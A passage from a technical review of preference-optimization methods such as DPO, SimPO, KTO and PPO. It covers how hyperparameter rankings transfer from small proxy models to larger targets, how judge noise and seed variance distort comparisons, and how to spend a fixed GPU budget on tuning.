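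If language models behave the same way, the gap between methods depends on task difficulty as well as parameter count. It would be small when a model can't learn much from the data, larger at intermediate difficulty, and small again when the task is easy. This could explain why the eight methods were close on both 3B tasks, one easy and one hard. It would also mean that the six-point gap between DPO and ASFT at 8B might shrink at 70B. The evidence is limited, since the largest language model in the study had 14B parameters and no experiment followed the gap until it closed.

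The grouping has better support. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, the division into pairwise and pointwise gave the largest gap on all four chat measures at Llama 8B and on two of the four at 3B. A random division would give the largest gap on any one measure one time in 70. So the difference between the types of loss becomes clearer at 8B; the size of the advantage changes, but the order does not reverse.

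### PPO, KTO and other methods at one size

Tuned methods can also differ noticeably at small sizes. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared seventeen algorithms on a 2B Gemma model, using more than 3,500 training runs. The study swept three settings for each algorithm, with three values per setting, then compared the best versions with the SFT model on 200 prompts. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, and a 7B model judged the results. The table shows some of the win rates.

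| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| DQN | 35% | 42% |

REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement-learning method that raises the probability of responses with above-average rewards. DQN (deep Q-networks) instead learns to predict the reward of each possible next token.

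Several methods were close together at the top, but the gap between the best and worst on summaries was 40 points. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 69% has a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to rank the leaders reliably but small enough to distinguish them from the worst methods. The judge was also only 70% accurate. Tuning may make several good algorithms hard to tell apart, but it evidently doesn't make every algorithm equally good.

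Some rankings changed between tasks even though the model was the same. IPO matched DPO on summaries but was 18 points behind it on the other task. So if a ranking reverses between a small model on one task and a larger model on another, we can't attribute the reversal to size without testing whether the task caused it.

The tuning may have been incomplete too. For summaries with a learned reward, most algorithms did best at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the lowest value in the main grid, so a lower one might have worked better. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on one algorithm could give better results than their broad survey.

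PPO and DPO results from separate papers are hard to compare. DPO beat PPO by 10 or 11 points on this 2B model, while earlier work by the Tulu team, including *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found PPO slightly ahead on several benchmarks. But Spangher and colleagues used online DPO, so PPO lost its usual advantage of training on new responses from the policy. The data, reward models and tuning also differed. Because of these differences, the studies can't show whether the ranking of PPO and DPO changes with model size.

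KTO was about 12 points behind online DPO on summaries at 2B. In Li's GSM8K runs, it was two points ahead of DPO at 1.5B and nearly four behind at 7B. Those runs don't establish that the ranking reversed, because the 1.5B lead is no larger than the variation between seeds. KTO's three runs ranged from 48.9% to 53.2%.

An older Anthropic experiment gives clearer evidence that model size can change whether preference training helps at all. In 2022, Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models from 13M to 52B parameters. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the training lowered small models' scores on standard language benchmarks but raised those of the 13B and 52B models on nearly all the evaluations. A team that had tested the training only on a small model might therefore have rejected it. However, the experiment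 compared training with no training, so it doesn't show that competing algorithms change rank with size.

### Separating size from tuning

In Li's study, SFT beats DPO at 1.5B but falls behind it at 7B. This is the study's best-supported reversal because it holds with both ways of extracting answers, but its cause is unclear because the two methods were trained on different data. SimPO's move from worst to best is less certain and may result mainly from unsuitable settings. The order of DPO, IPO and KTO is too uncertain at either size to say that it reversed.

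The useful test that needs the least compute would be to retune SimPO at 1.5B. One run took 14 minutes on a single GPU, so a grid of three learning rates and four values of $\beta$, with the margin set to half of $\beta$, would take about three GPU-hours. If SimPO caught up with DPO, its poor result at small sizes would be due to poor tuning, and there would be no reversal to explain. If it stayed ten points behind at every setting, Li's explanation would be much more convincing.

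Testing the 7B result would take longer. SFT, DPO and SimPO each need LoRA runs at several learning rates, including $10^{-5}$, which is closer to the usual LoRA range. Three rates for each method would take about 51 GPU-hours by Li's timings. SFT should train on the preferred responses from the same pairs that DPO and SimPO use. Each method's best setting then needs several runs with different data orders, and the final comparison should use questions that were not used to choose the settings.

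Full fine-tuning at 7B, again with separate tuning for each method, would add the comparison missing from Li's design. If size causes the reversal, the ranking at 7B should differ from the ranking at 1.5B under both full fine-tuning and LoRA. If the ranking changes only under LoRA, then LoRA is responsible. If SFT matches DPO when both train on the same responses, the reversal came from GSM8K's worked solutions, from which a 7B model had little left to learn.

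## How evaluation and noise distort small-model comparisons

Suppose that a small model and a large one really do rank every recipe in the same order. A team could still see two different orders, because it has only noisy measurements of the true scores. If the errors are independent, the correlation that the team observes is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\sigma_P^2/s_P^2\right)\left(1+\sigma_T^2/s_T^2\right)}}$$

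Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the true scores across settings, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $P$ and $T$ stand for proxy and target. If $\sigma$ equals $s$ on the proxy and is half of $s$ on the target, a true correlation of 1 appears as 0.63. Measuring the wrong thing, or tuning one method more than another, can also mislead a team.

### When small models give too little signal

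In the 3B comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the AlpacaEval 2 scores contain no clear evidence of any ranking among the eight methods. Each score had a standard error of about 0.5 points. Eight equally good methods with independent errors of that size would typically spread over about 1.4 points, more than the 1.1 points observed. At 8B, the standard errors were about 0.8 points, but the scores spread over 7.4 points.

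Mahadik and colleagues checked their chat scores by having two judge models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, score the same responses with the same prompts. The table shows the rank correlation between the two judges' orderings of the nine shared DPO settings.

| Benchmark | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| MT-Bench | −0.17 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
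| AlpacaEval | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Average of the four | −0.27 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

From 1.7B up, the judges ranked the settings in nearly the same order, but at 0.6B, the setting a team chose would have depended on which judge it used. The correlation of −0.27 doesn't show that the judges had opposite preferences, because two unrelated orderings of nine settings have a correlation at least that far from zero about half the time. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the 0.6B model's responses may have been too alike to tell apart, and they warn against using very small models as proxies. Similar responses are a weaker explanation for the Elo correlation of −0.73, because random judgments would usually give a correlation closer to zero. The two judges may have favored different kinds of weak answers.

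This problem affects only scores that come from a judge. Chen and colleagues also used proxy models with 0.5B to 1B parameters, but they checked the models' answers with a program.

A single judge can also disagree with itself. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an experiment that put each question to a judge model 50 times. On average, 14% of the verdicts flipped, and on the worst question 56% did. If flips are equally likely in both directions, a true win rate of 55% appears as

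$$0.55 \times 0.86 + 0.45 \times 0.14 \approx 53.6\%$$

A 14% flip rate shrinks the lead over a 50% win rate by 28%, so a team needs nearly twice as many comparisons to detect it. Taking the majority of 11 verdicts cut the expected number of wrong outcomes per 100 questions from about 14 to about 5. It would have left fewer than one if every question had the same flip rate, so most of the remaining errors probably come from near-ties. Near-ties are likely to be common when a team compares similar settings on a weak model.

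Judge noise matters most near the top of a ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, repeated its judged measurements ten times. The uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking. A small trial scored this way could rule out bad settings but fail to rank the good ones.

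### Choosing by validation loss

A team could avoid judges by choosing the setting with the lowest DPO loss on held-out preference pairs, which takes very little extra compute. In the main Qwen3 runs, that choice had an average regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks and 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. If scores were spread evenly between best and worst, a random choice would have a regret of about 0.5. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

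The loss is a poor guide partly because it depends on beta as well as on the model. A trained model might shift the log-probability gap by 20 nats toward the preferred response on some pairs and by 20 nats toward the rejected response on the rest. The table gives this model's average loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, at two values of beta.

| Pairs with the right direction | Loss at beta 0.01 | Loss at beta 0.04 |
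|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.678 | 0.691 |
| 70% | 0.658 | 0.611 |

The model is the same in both columns, so the differences in loss don't reflect model quality. The higher beta gives a higher loss in the first row and a lower loss in the second. Comparing losses between runs trained with different betas mixes this effect with any real difference between the models.

Validation loss measures how a model ranks existing responses, whereas a chat benchmark tests the responses the model writes. Lambert points out that DPO can lower its loss while making the preferred response less likely.

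To remove the effect of beta, Mahadik and colleagues ranked the learning rates within each beta and then pooled the ranks. They did the same with reward accuracy, the share of training pairs on which the policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred response. Multiplying the rewards by a positive beta can't change that share. The table shows each signal's correlation with the all-benchmark score. A positive correlation means that lower loss, or higher accuracy, went with a better score.

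| Qwen3 model | Loss, all settings | Loss, fixed beta | Reward accuracy, fixed beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Fixing beta made the loss much more useful at 14B but not at 0.6B or 4B, so differences in beta are only part of the problem. The correlations are imprecise because there were only a few learning rates per beta.

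Reward accuracy looks like an excellent signal for choosing settings on the two smallest models but is nearly useless on the others. A team that used small models to pick its selection metric, as well as the settings themselves, would have adopted reward accuracy and been misled at 4B and above.

Validation loss did better in the team's earlier search, where the lowest-loss trial had an average regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. That search allowed betas up to 1, so it probably included more bad settings, which makes the regret of any reasonable choice look smaller. Even in that search, the lowest-loss trial at 1.7B ranked 16th of 18 on chat.

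### When benchmarks favour different settings

At 8B, a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ scored best on the chat benchmarks, while $4 \times 10^{-6}$ scored best on the static ones. If the two groups measure different abilities, extra data would not remove this conflict. At 0.6B and 1.7B, the best rates for the two groups were only a factor of two apart, although at each size the highest rate tested scored best on one of the groups. Trials on those models would have suggested that the choice of benchmark hardly mattered.

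Averaging all the benchmarks hides the conflict because the seven static benchmarks make up most of the score. When Mahadik and colleagues changed only the weights, so that the two groups counted equally, the best learning rate fell by half at 4B, from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1 \times 10^{-6}$, and by a factor of 2.5 at 8B, from $1 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-7}$.

The chat benchmarks agreed much better than the static ones did. Depending on model size, the average rank correlation between two chat benchmarks was 0.47 to 0.84, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for two static benchmarks. Some pairs of static benchmarks agreed strongly and others ranked the settings in nearly opposite orders, so their correlations partly cancel out in the average. The team's choice of benchmarks also affected which setting won less on chat than on static benchmarks.

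Mahadik and colleagues caution that agreement among the four chat benchmarks doesn't show that they measure true quality. The static benchmarks were chosen to cover different abilities, so some disagreement among them is expected. But the chat benchmarks all rely on a judge model and could share its biases. If the judge gave long answers higher scores, all four might favour the setting that produced the longest ones.

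Other research on judges supports this caution. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that some gave very consistent verdicts but strongly favoured responses because of their position in the prompt. For every judge, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. The same tests found almost no bias towards long answers, so length bias may be a smaller problem with recent judges. Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability.

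Agreement between benchmarks on small models may not carry over to a larger one either. On Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, AlpacaEval ranked the DPO settings much as the other three chat benchmarks did, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.95. On Llama 3.1 8B, its correlations with them were all negative, from −0.17 to −0.42, while the other three still agreed closely. Mahadik and colleagues suspect the cause is AlpacaEval's scoring method, in which the judge answers with a single token and gives no reasoning, but they didn't test this.

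### How often single runs pick the wrong method

Training the same recipe twice can give different scores, because the random seed changes the order of the data and, with LoRA, the initial values of the added matrices. Suppose that method A is truly better than method B by $\delta$ points, that scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a team averages $n$ runs of each. If the variation is normally distributed, the chance that B comes out ahead is

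$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a true difference of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2, a single run of each method picks the wrong one about 36% of the time. Five runs of each reduce this to about 21%, and getting it down to 5% takes about 22 runs of each.

A standard deviation of 2 points is plausible for a single benchmark but not universal. In Li's comparison of DPO variants at 1.5B, standard DPO had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on GSM8K over five runs, while three later runs with corrected seeds gave 0.6. Estimates from so few runs are imprecise, and these two are compatible with the same true value.

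Li's two DPO runs at 3B scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li suggests that training may become less stable as models grow, but two runs are too few to support this conclusion, especially since answer format strongly affected the 3B scores.

Other recent work gives a similar range. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports two seeds for each of two methods on a 9B model. KTO scored 47.8% and 50.3%, while SimPO scored 57.2% both times. The 2.5-point difference between the KTO runs is large, but it couldn't have reversed that comparison. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that repeating one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds produced about twice as much variation as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions, so an error bar based only on the number of questions would have been far too narrow.

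Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the noise, but the differences between methods may also be small. *QLPO* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant designed to shorten responses, using three seeds and five benchmarks. On Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO averaged 43.0% accuracy and the variant 43.4%, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.6. If these were the true values, comparing one run of each method would give the wrong ranking on accuracy about a third of the time. The ranking on response length would almost never be wrong, since the variant nearly halved it.

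Noise also casts less doubt on the broader finding that preference training helps. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which uses DPO to train a model to describe its own internal activations, reports a gain over SFT at 4B much larger than the variation across five seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed.

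However, researchers often have results from only one run. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a single seed for its main comparisons to save compute.

### Tuning one method more than another

A method tested with more settings can look better by chance. If all settings are equally good, the best of nine noisy scores will on average be about 1.49 standard deviations above their true average, and the best of three about 0.85. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a method with nine trials gains about 1.3 points over an equally good method with three. It also comes out ahead 75% of the time, because it has nine of the 12 runs and each run is equally likely to score highest.

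The advantage from running more trials is enough to hide a real difference. If the method with three trials is truly 1 point better, the method with more trials will still appear about 0.3 points better on average. These figures assume that noise is independent across trials. Neighbouring settings trained with the same seed may have similar errors, which would reduce the advantage.

Unequal tuning is easy to introduce by accident. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports using recommended settings for its baseline but searching four learning rates for its new method. By the same calculation, if scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of four equally good settings would gain about 2 points from luck. The search could also have found a learning rate that suited the new method better, while the baseline got no search. Part of the reported improvement could therefore come from the tuning, though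 this doesn't show that all of it does.

Giving both methods the same number of trials doesn't fully solve the problem, because the method with noisier results gains more from luck. In Li's corrected runs at 1.5B, IPO averaged 52.2% and KTO 51.2% over three seeds, and IPO scored higher in two of the three. But the best KTO run scored 53.2% and the best IPO run 52.5%, so a team that compared only top scores would have chosen KTO.

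Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared the average of each method's three best settings. At 8B, every pairwise method still beat every pointwise method on AlpacaEval 2, so the gap didn't depend on one lucky setting.

Choosing settings on prompts separate from the test set removes another source of luck, because a setting can't win just by happening to suit the test questions. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chooses its DPO and PPO settings using win rates on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, not AlpacaEval test scores. Luck from the random seed remains, because both sets of prompts test the same trained model.

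A lucky seed is a real benefit when a team releases the trained checkpoint, so *Delta Learning Hypothesis* could reasonably keep the best of five seeds. But a team that tunes on a proxy transfers only the settings to the target, which starts from its own checkpoint, so any part of the proxy's score that came from a lucky seed is lost.

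## Choosing a recipe for a production model on a limited budget

A team with a fixed number of GPU-hours can use them for a full sweep on a small proxy model, short runs of the target model, or a proxy sweep followed by a few target runs. The best plan depends on how many GPU-hours each kind of trial takes and how well it predicts the ranking of the finished target models.

### Stopping target runs early

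Mahadik and colleagues scored checkpoints throughout their DPO runs, which shows how early the final ranking of the settings appears. The table gives the rank correlation between scores about 30% of the way through training and final scores.

| Qwen3 model | Dolci, all benchmarks | UltraFeedback, chat benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
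| 14B | 0.63 | 0.65 |

At 4B on Dolci, the setting that led at this point also finished first, so choosing it early gave zero regret. Using the setting chosen at 1.7B instead gave a regret of 0.997. With Llama, the eventual winner also led after 20% of training at 3B and 8B. At 1B, it didn't take the lead until step 1,400 of about 2,031, and choosing the early leader gave a regret of 0.145.

Stopping even sooner is risky. On UltraFeedback, the correlation at 1.7B was only 0.08 after 20% of training. On Dolci, the 8B and 14B chat rankings at step 200 predicted the final ones poorly. The learning rate rises from zero over roughly the first 200 steps, so the models had probably changed little by then.

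After that climb, the learning rate falls steadily to zero, so early steps are larger than later ones. The learning rates of the first 600 steps add up to about 45% of the total for the run, which may be why the first 30% of a run is so informative. To get the same benefit, a team should set the schedule for the full length and stop partway. It can then resume the best runs from their checkpoints.

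These correlations may overstate how well early scores predict final scores for a team choosing among good settings. They cover every setting tested at each size, including four at 4B with a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$, which was probably far too high and easy to rule out. The early and final scores also come from the same run, so random variation in that run affects both. This isn't a problem if the team finishes and releases that run, but the ranking might change if it retrained the winner with a new seed.

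Damage can also appear after a short run would have ended, as with the decline in Rafailov and colleagues' low-beta Pythia runs, so it is safer to finish several of the leading runs than just one.

### What each plan costs

Mahadik and colleagues trained 17 settings at 14B in 2,809 H100 GPU-hours, or about 165 each. They trained ten at 1.7B in 315 GPU-hours, or about 32 each. At that rate, nine runs at 1.7B would take about 280 GPU-hours. Every plan in the next table includes at least one complete 14B run, because the team needs a model to release.

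| Plan for a 14B model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Nine complete 14B runs | 1,490 |
| Nine 14B runs to 30%, then finish the best one | 560 |
| Nine 14B runs to 30%, then finish the best three | 790 |
| Nine 1.7B runs, then one 14B run with the best setting | 450 |
| Nine 1.7B runs, then three 14B runs with the best three settings | 780 |

Finishing three runs instead of one is worth the extra compute. Suppose again that early and final scores follow a joint normal distribution. A rank correlation of 0.63 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.65. Finishing only the leader gives an expected final score of

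$$0.65 \times 1.49 \approx 0.96$$

standard deviations above the average setting. That is hardly better than spending the same compute on three or four complete runs, which would give 0.85 or 1.03. Finishing the top three gives about 1.35, compared with 1.49 for nine complete runs, at roughly half the cost.

The two plans that end with three complete 14B runs cost nearly the same, so the better plan is the one that ranks the nine settings more accurately. The ranking from the short 14B runs had a correlation of 0.63 with the final ranking, whereas the 1.7B model's ranking correlated negatively with that of every larger model. A proxy sweep would be the better choice if the proxy agreed with the target as closely as in the five-setting maths test by Chen and colleagues, but a team can't know that without running some settings on the target.

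Proxies become more attractive as the target model grows. By the timings in *Tulu 3*, a DPO run took 80 GPU-hours at 8B and 1,216 at 70B, so nine complete 8B runs use about as much compute as two 70B runs stopped at 30%. A team with compute for only three or four short runs at 70B needs a proxy or a scaling rule to decide which settings to try. There also seem to be no published correlations between partial-run and full-run results above 14B.

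Evaluation requires compute beyond that used for training. Mahadik and colleagues used 614 GPU-hours to evaluate their 14B runs and 356 to evaluate their 1.7B runs, more than they used to train the 1.7B models. They scored about 11 checkpoints per run with two judges, which took roughly 3 GPU-hours per checkpoint at either size. Scoring one checkpoint adds about 10% to the GPU-hours for a 1.7B run but only 2% for a complete 14B run.

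### Successive halving

Successive halving drops weak settings in several stages. A team starts many runs, stops the worse half at an early checkpoint, trains the rest for longer and halves the field again. Mahadik and colleagues simulated a version with comparisons at steps 400, 800 and 1,600. With eight settings, the total number of steps is

$$8 \times 400 + 4 \times 400 + 2 \times 800 + 1 \times 431 = 6{,}831$$

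This equals about 3.4 complete runs, or 555 GPU-hours at 14B. Training nine settings to 30% and finishing one takes almost the same compute. Successive halving compares the last few settings later in training, when their scores are more reliable, but it makes the first cut earlier.

The simulation compared five search methods without training any new models. At each size, the team fitted statistical models to the existing runs to predict the chat score for any learning rate and beta within the tested range. Random search picks settings by chance and finishes every run. TPE and CQR also finish every run but use earlier results to choose new settings. ASHA applies successive halving without waiting for all runs to reach the same checkpoint, and BOHB adds a model that proposes settings.

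The next table gives each method's average gain over random search with a budget of 16 complete runs, according to one of the four fitted models. The gains are in units of the standardised chat score.

| Search method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| CQR | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| ASHA | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
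| BOHB | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

ASHA had the largest gain at 14B and none at 8B, so even the choice of search method didn't carry over reliably between sizes. Averaged over the sizes, CQR was the only method that clearly beat random search under all four fitted models, with gains of 0.08 to 0.16.

With a budget of two complete runs, no method did detectably better than random search, usually because the budget ran out before the methods had enough results to guide their choice of settings. The larger budget would take about 2,640 GPU-hours at 14B, nearly as much as the whole 17-setting grid. Based on this simulation, a team with compute for only a few runs has little reason to use adaptive search. A small grid with early stopping is simpler, and the team can inspect every result.

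The simulated gains also depend on predicted results for settings between the measured ones. At 0.6B and 1.7B, the fitted models used data from only ten measured settings, each trained once.

### What developers retune at the final size

Open projects have often kept the structure of a recipe and retuned its learning rate. *Tulu 3* chose its DPO variant using an early SFT checkpoint and UltraFeedback. Length-normalised DPO raised the checkpoint's average score from 55.7 to 57.3, while standard DPO, SimPO and PPO all lowered it, some only slightly. The 70B recipe kept this algorithm, a beta of 5, one epoch of training and the same warm-up, but the team searched again for the learning rate and chose a different final data mixture.

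The comparison of algorithms was uneven, with six trials for length-normalised DPO and only one, lasting three epochs, for standard DPO. At the winning learning rate and beta, cutting length-normalised DPO from three epochs to one raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3. Standard DPO might also have improved with shorter training, so the algorithm used for the 70B model may have won mainly because of its training length.

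The choice between DPO and PPO depended partly on compute. In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO, and a run took 28 hours on two machines compared with 4 hours on one for DPO, or 14 times the compute. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better. On a fixed budget, DPO's lower compute use also allows more tuning.

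Random variation may also be larger on the target model, which is another reason to test there. In *Tulu 3*, five SFT runs at 8B with different seeds had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, while three at 70B scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. That 2.6-point spread is nearly as large as the 3.2-point difference between the two learning rates in the 70B DPO test. Three seeds are few, and DPO may vary less than SFT, but a team that measured noise only at 8B could have been much too confident at 70B.

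The same project became more cautious over time about reusing settings across model sizes. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) lists one DPO learning rate and beta for all the earlier Tulu 2 models, up to 70B, but halves the SFT learning rate at 70B. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports choosing settings for the 32B model independently of the 7B and 13B ones. *Olmo 3* reports carrying its method of building preference pairs from 7B to 32B, but still sweeping learning rates to select SFT checkpoints.

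Settings seem easiest to reuse when the model stays the same. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the SFT settings for its largest models worked well across different training rounds and data mixtures. Its DPO learning rate was $10^{-5}$, 50 times the rate *Tulu 3* used for a 70B model built on Llama 3.1. The two recipes used different losses and data, so neither rate is necessarily wrong, but using one recipe's rate in the other would be very risky.

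Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, which describes the training of the 3B model SmolLM3, recommends tuning almost entirely on the target model. The team kept its post-training trials small by using less data or a simpler algorithm, and almost never used a different base model, because behaviour depends too much on the model. Results were fairly stable with anywhere from 2,000 to 340,000 preference pairs, which supports using smaller data sets in early trials. Tuning on the target model is much easier to afford at 3B than at 70B.

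The playbook suggests searching for a preference-optimization learning rate 5 to 20 times lower than the SFT rate. *Tulu 3* used a rate ten times lower at both 8B and 70B, which fits this advice, but its team had also tuned the SFT rate for each size. Mahadik and colleagues used an SFT rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ at every size, so the suggested search range would be $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6 \times 10^{-6}$. The best rate at 14B was $4 \times 10^{-7}$, almost four times lower than the bottom of that range. The ratio may therefore be useful only when the SFT rate already suits the target model.

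Hugging Face found that a beta of 0.1 worked best and that lower values were harmful, whereas the Qwen3 models did best on Dolci at 0.01. The playbook also wrongly states that lower values keep the model closer to the reference, when in DPO higher values do. Its measurements are still useful, but a team that followed this explanation could adjust beta in the wrong direction.

Most of these accounts come from open projects. Frontier developers publish few sweeps, so outsiders can't tell how much those companies rely on proxies, scaling rules or direct tests. There is little public evidence on preference optimization above 14B parameters, and almost none at 70B.

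### A procedure for the target model

These results suggest treating the parts of a recipe differently.

| What to do | Parts of the recipe |
|---|---|
| Inherit | Training and evaluation code, prompts, method of building pairs, most of the data mixture, shortlist of algorithms |
| Rescale, then check | Learning rate, for changes in width, batch size, training length or a switch from LoRA to full fine-tuning |
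| Test on the target | Learning rate and beta together, last additions to the data, training length, any close choice between algorithms |

A proxy is good enough for the first row because it mostly has to rule out bad options. The team still has to regenerate any on-policy responses with the target model, and in reinforcement learning it should start from the proxy's best KL instead of the proxy's beta.

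The team should have its evaluations ready before it tunes anything. Hugging Face regrets starting to train SmolLM3 before many of its tests were ready. Mahadik and colleagues advise choosing a chat model with several chat benchmarks, then checking individual static benchmarks for drops in score. *Tulu 3* kept a separate set of benchmarks for the final models, so its developers couldn't tune to them by accident.

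For a 14B model with a 1.7B proxy, the search could start from the proxy's best shared learning rate, $4 \times 10^{-6}$, which the width rule lowers to $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. Because the rule often failed, the team should test a wide range around that value, such as $0.5$, $1.6$ and $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$. On the Qwen3 models, this range would have come close to the best rates for both the chat and static benchmarks. Testing three betas at each rate, also about a factor of three apart, gives nine settings.

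With about 1,000 GPU-hours, the team could train all nine to 30%, finish the best three and repeat the winner with a new seed. Training would take about 960 GPU-hours and scoring the 13 checkpoints about 40 more. If the repeat scored much lower, the gap between the finalists might be luck. The team should also score checkpoints from late in the completed runs, because the last one may not be the best.

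If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, the team should extend the grid before finishing any runs. An edge result can also mean that the selection metric is flawed. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, selecting beta by reward accuracy gave the lowest value, 0.01, for all models from 135M to 8B. The researchers then trained with three different betas instead of relying on that choice. If the preference data or the number of updates changes after the search, the team should test the learning rate again.

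Several signs suggest that a proxy is too small to guide these choices:

- Two judge models rank its settings differently, as they did for Qwen3 0.6B.
- The gaps between settings are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.
- Its scores depend mostly on whether it writes answers in the required format.
- In GRPO, most groups of responses are entirely wrong and give no reward signal.
- No setting improves on the SFT checkpoint, although the same data helps larger models.

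A proxy can pass all these checks and still be misleading. Results on Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B agreed closely with each other but not with those on the 4B model, so comparing two small proxies would have given false confidence. A better check is to run the proxy's best and worst settings on the target for 30% of training, which takes about 100 GPU-hours at 14B. If the proxy's worst setting is ahead, the team should ignore the proxy's ranking and use the rest of its budget on the target.
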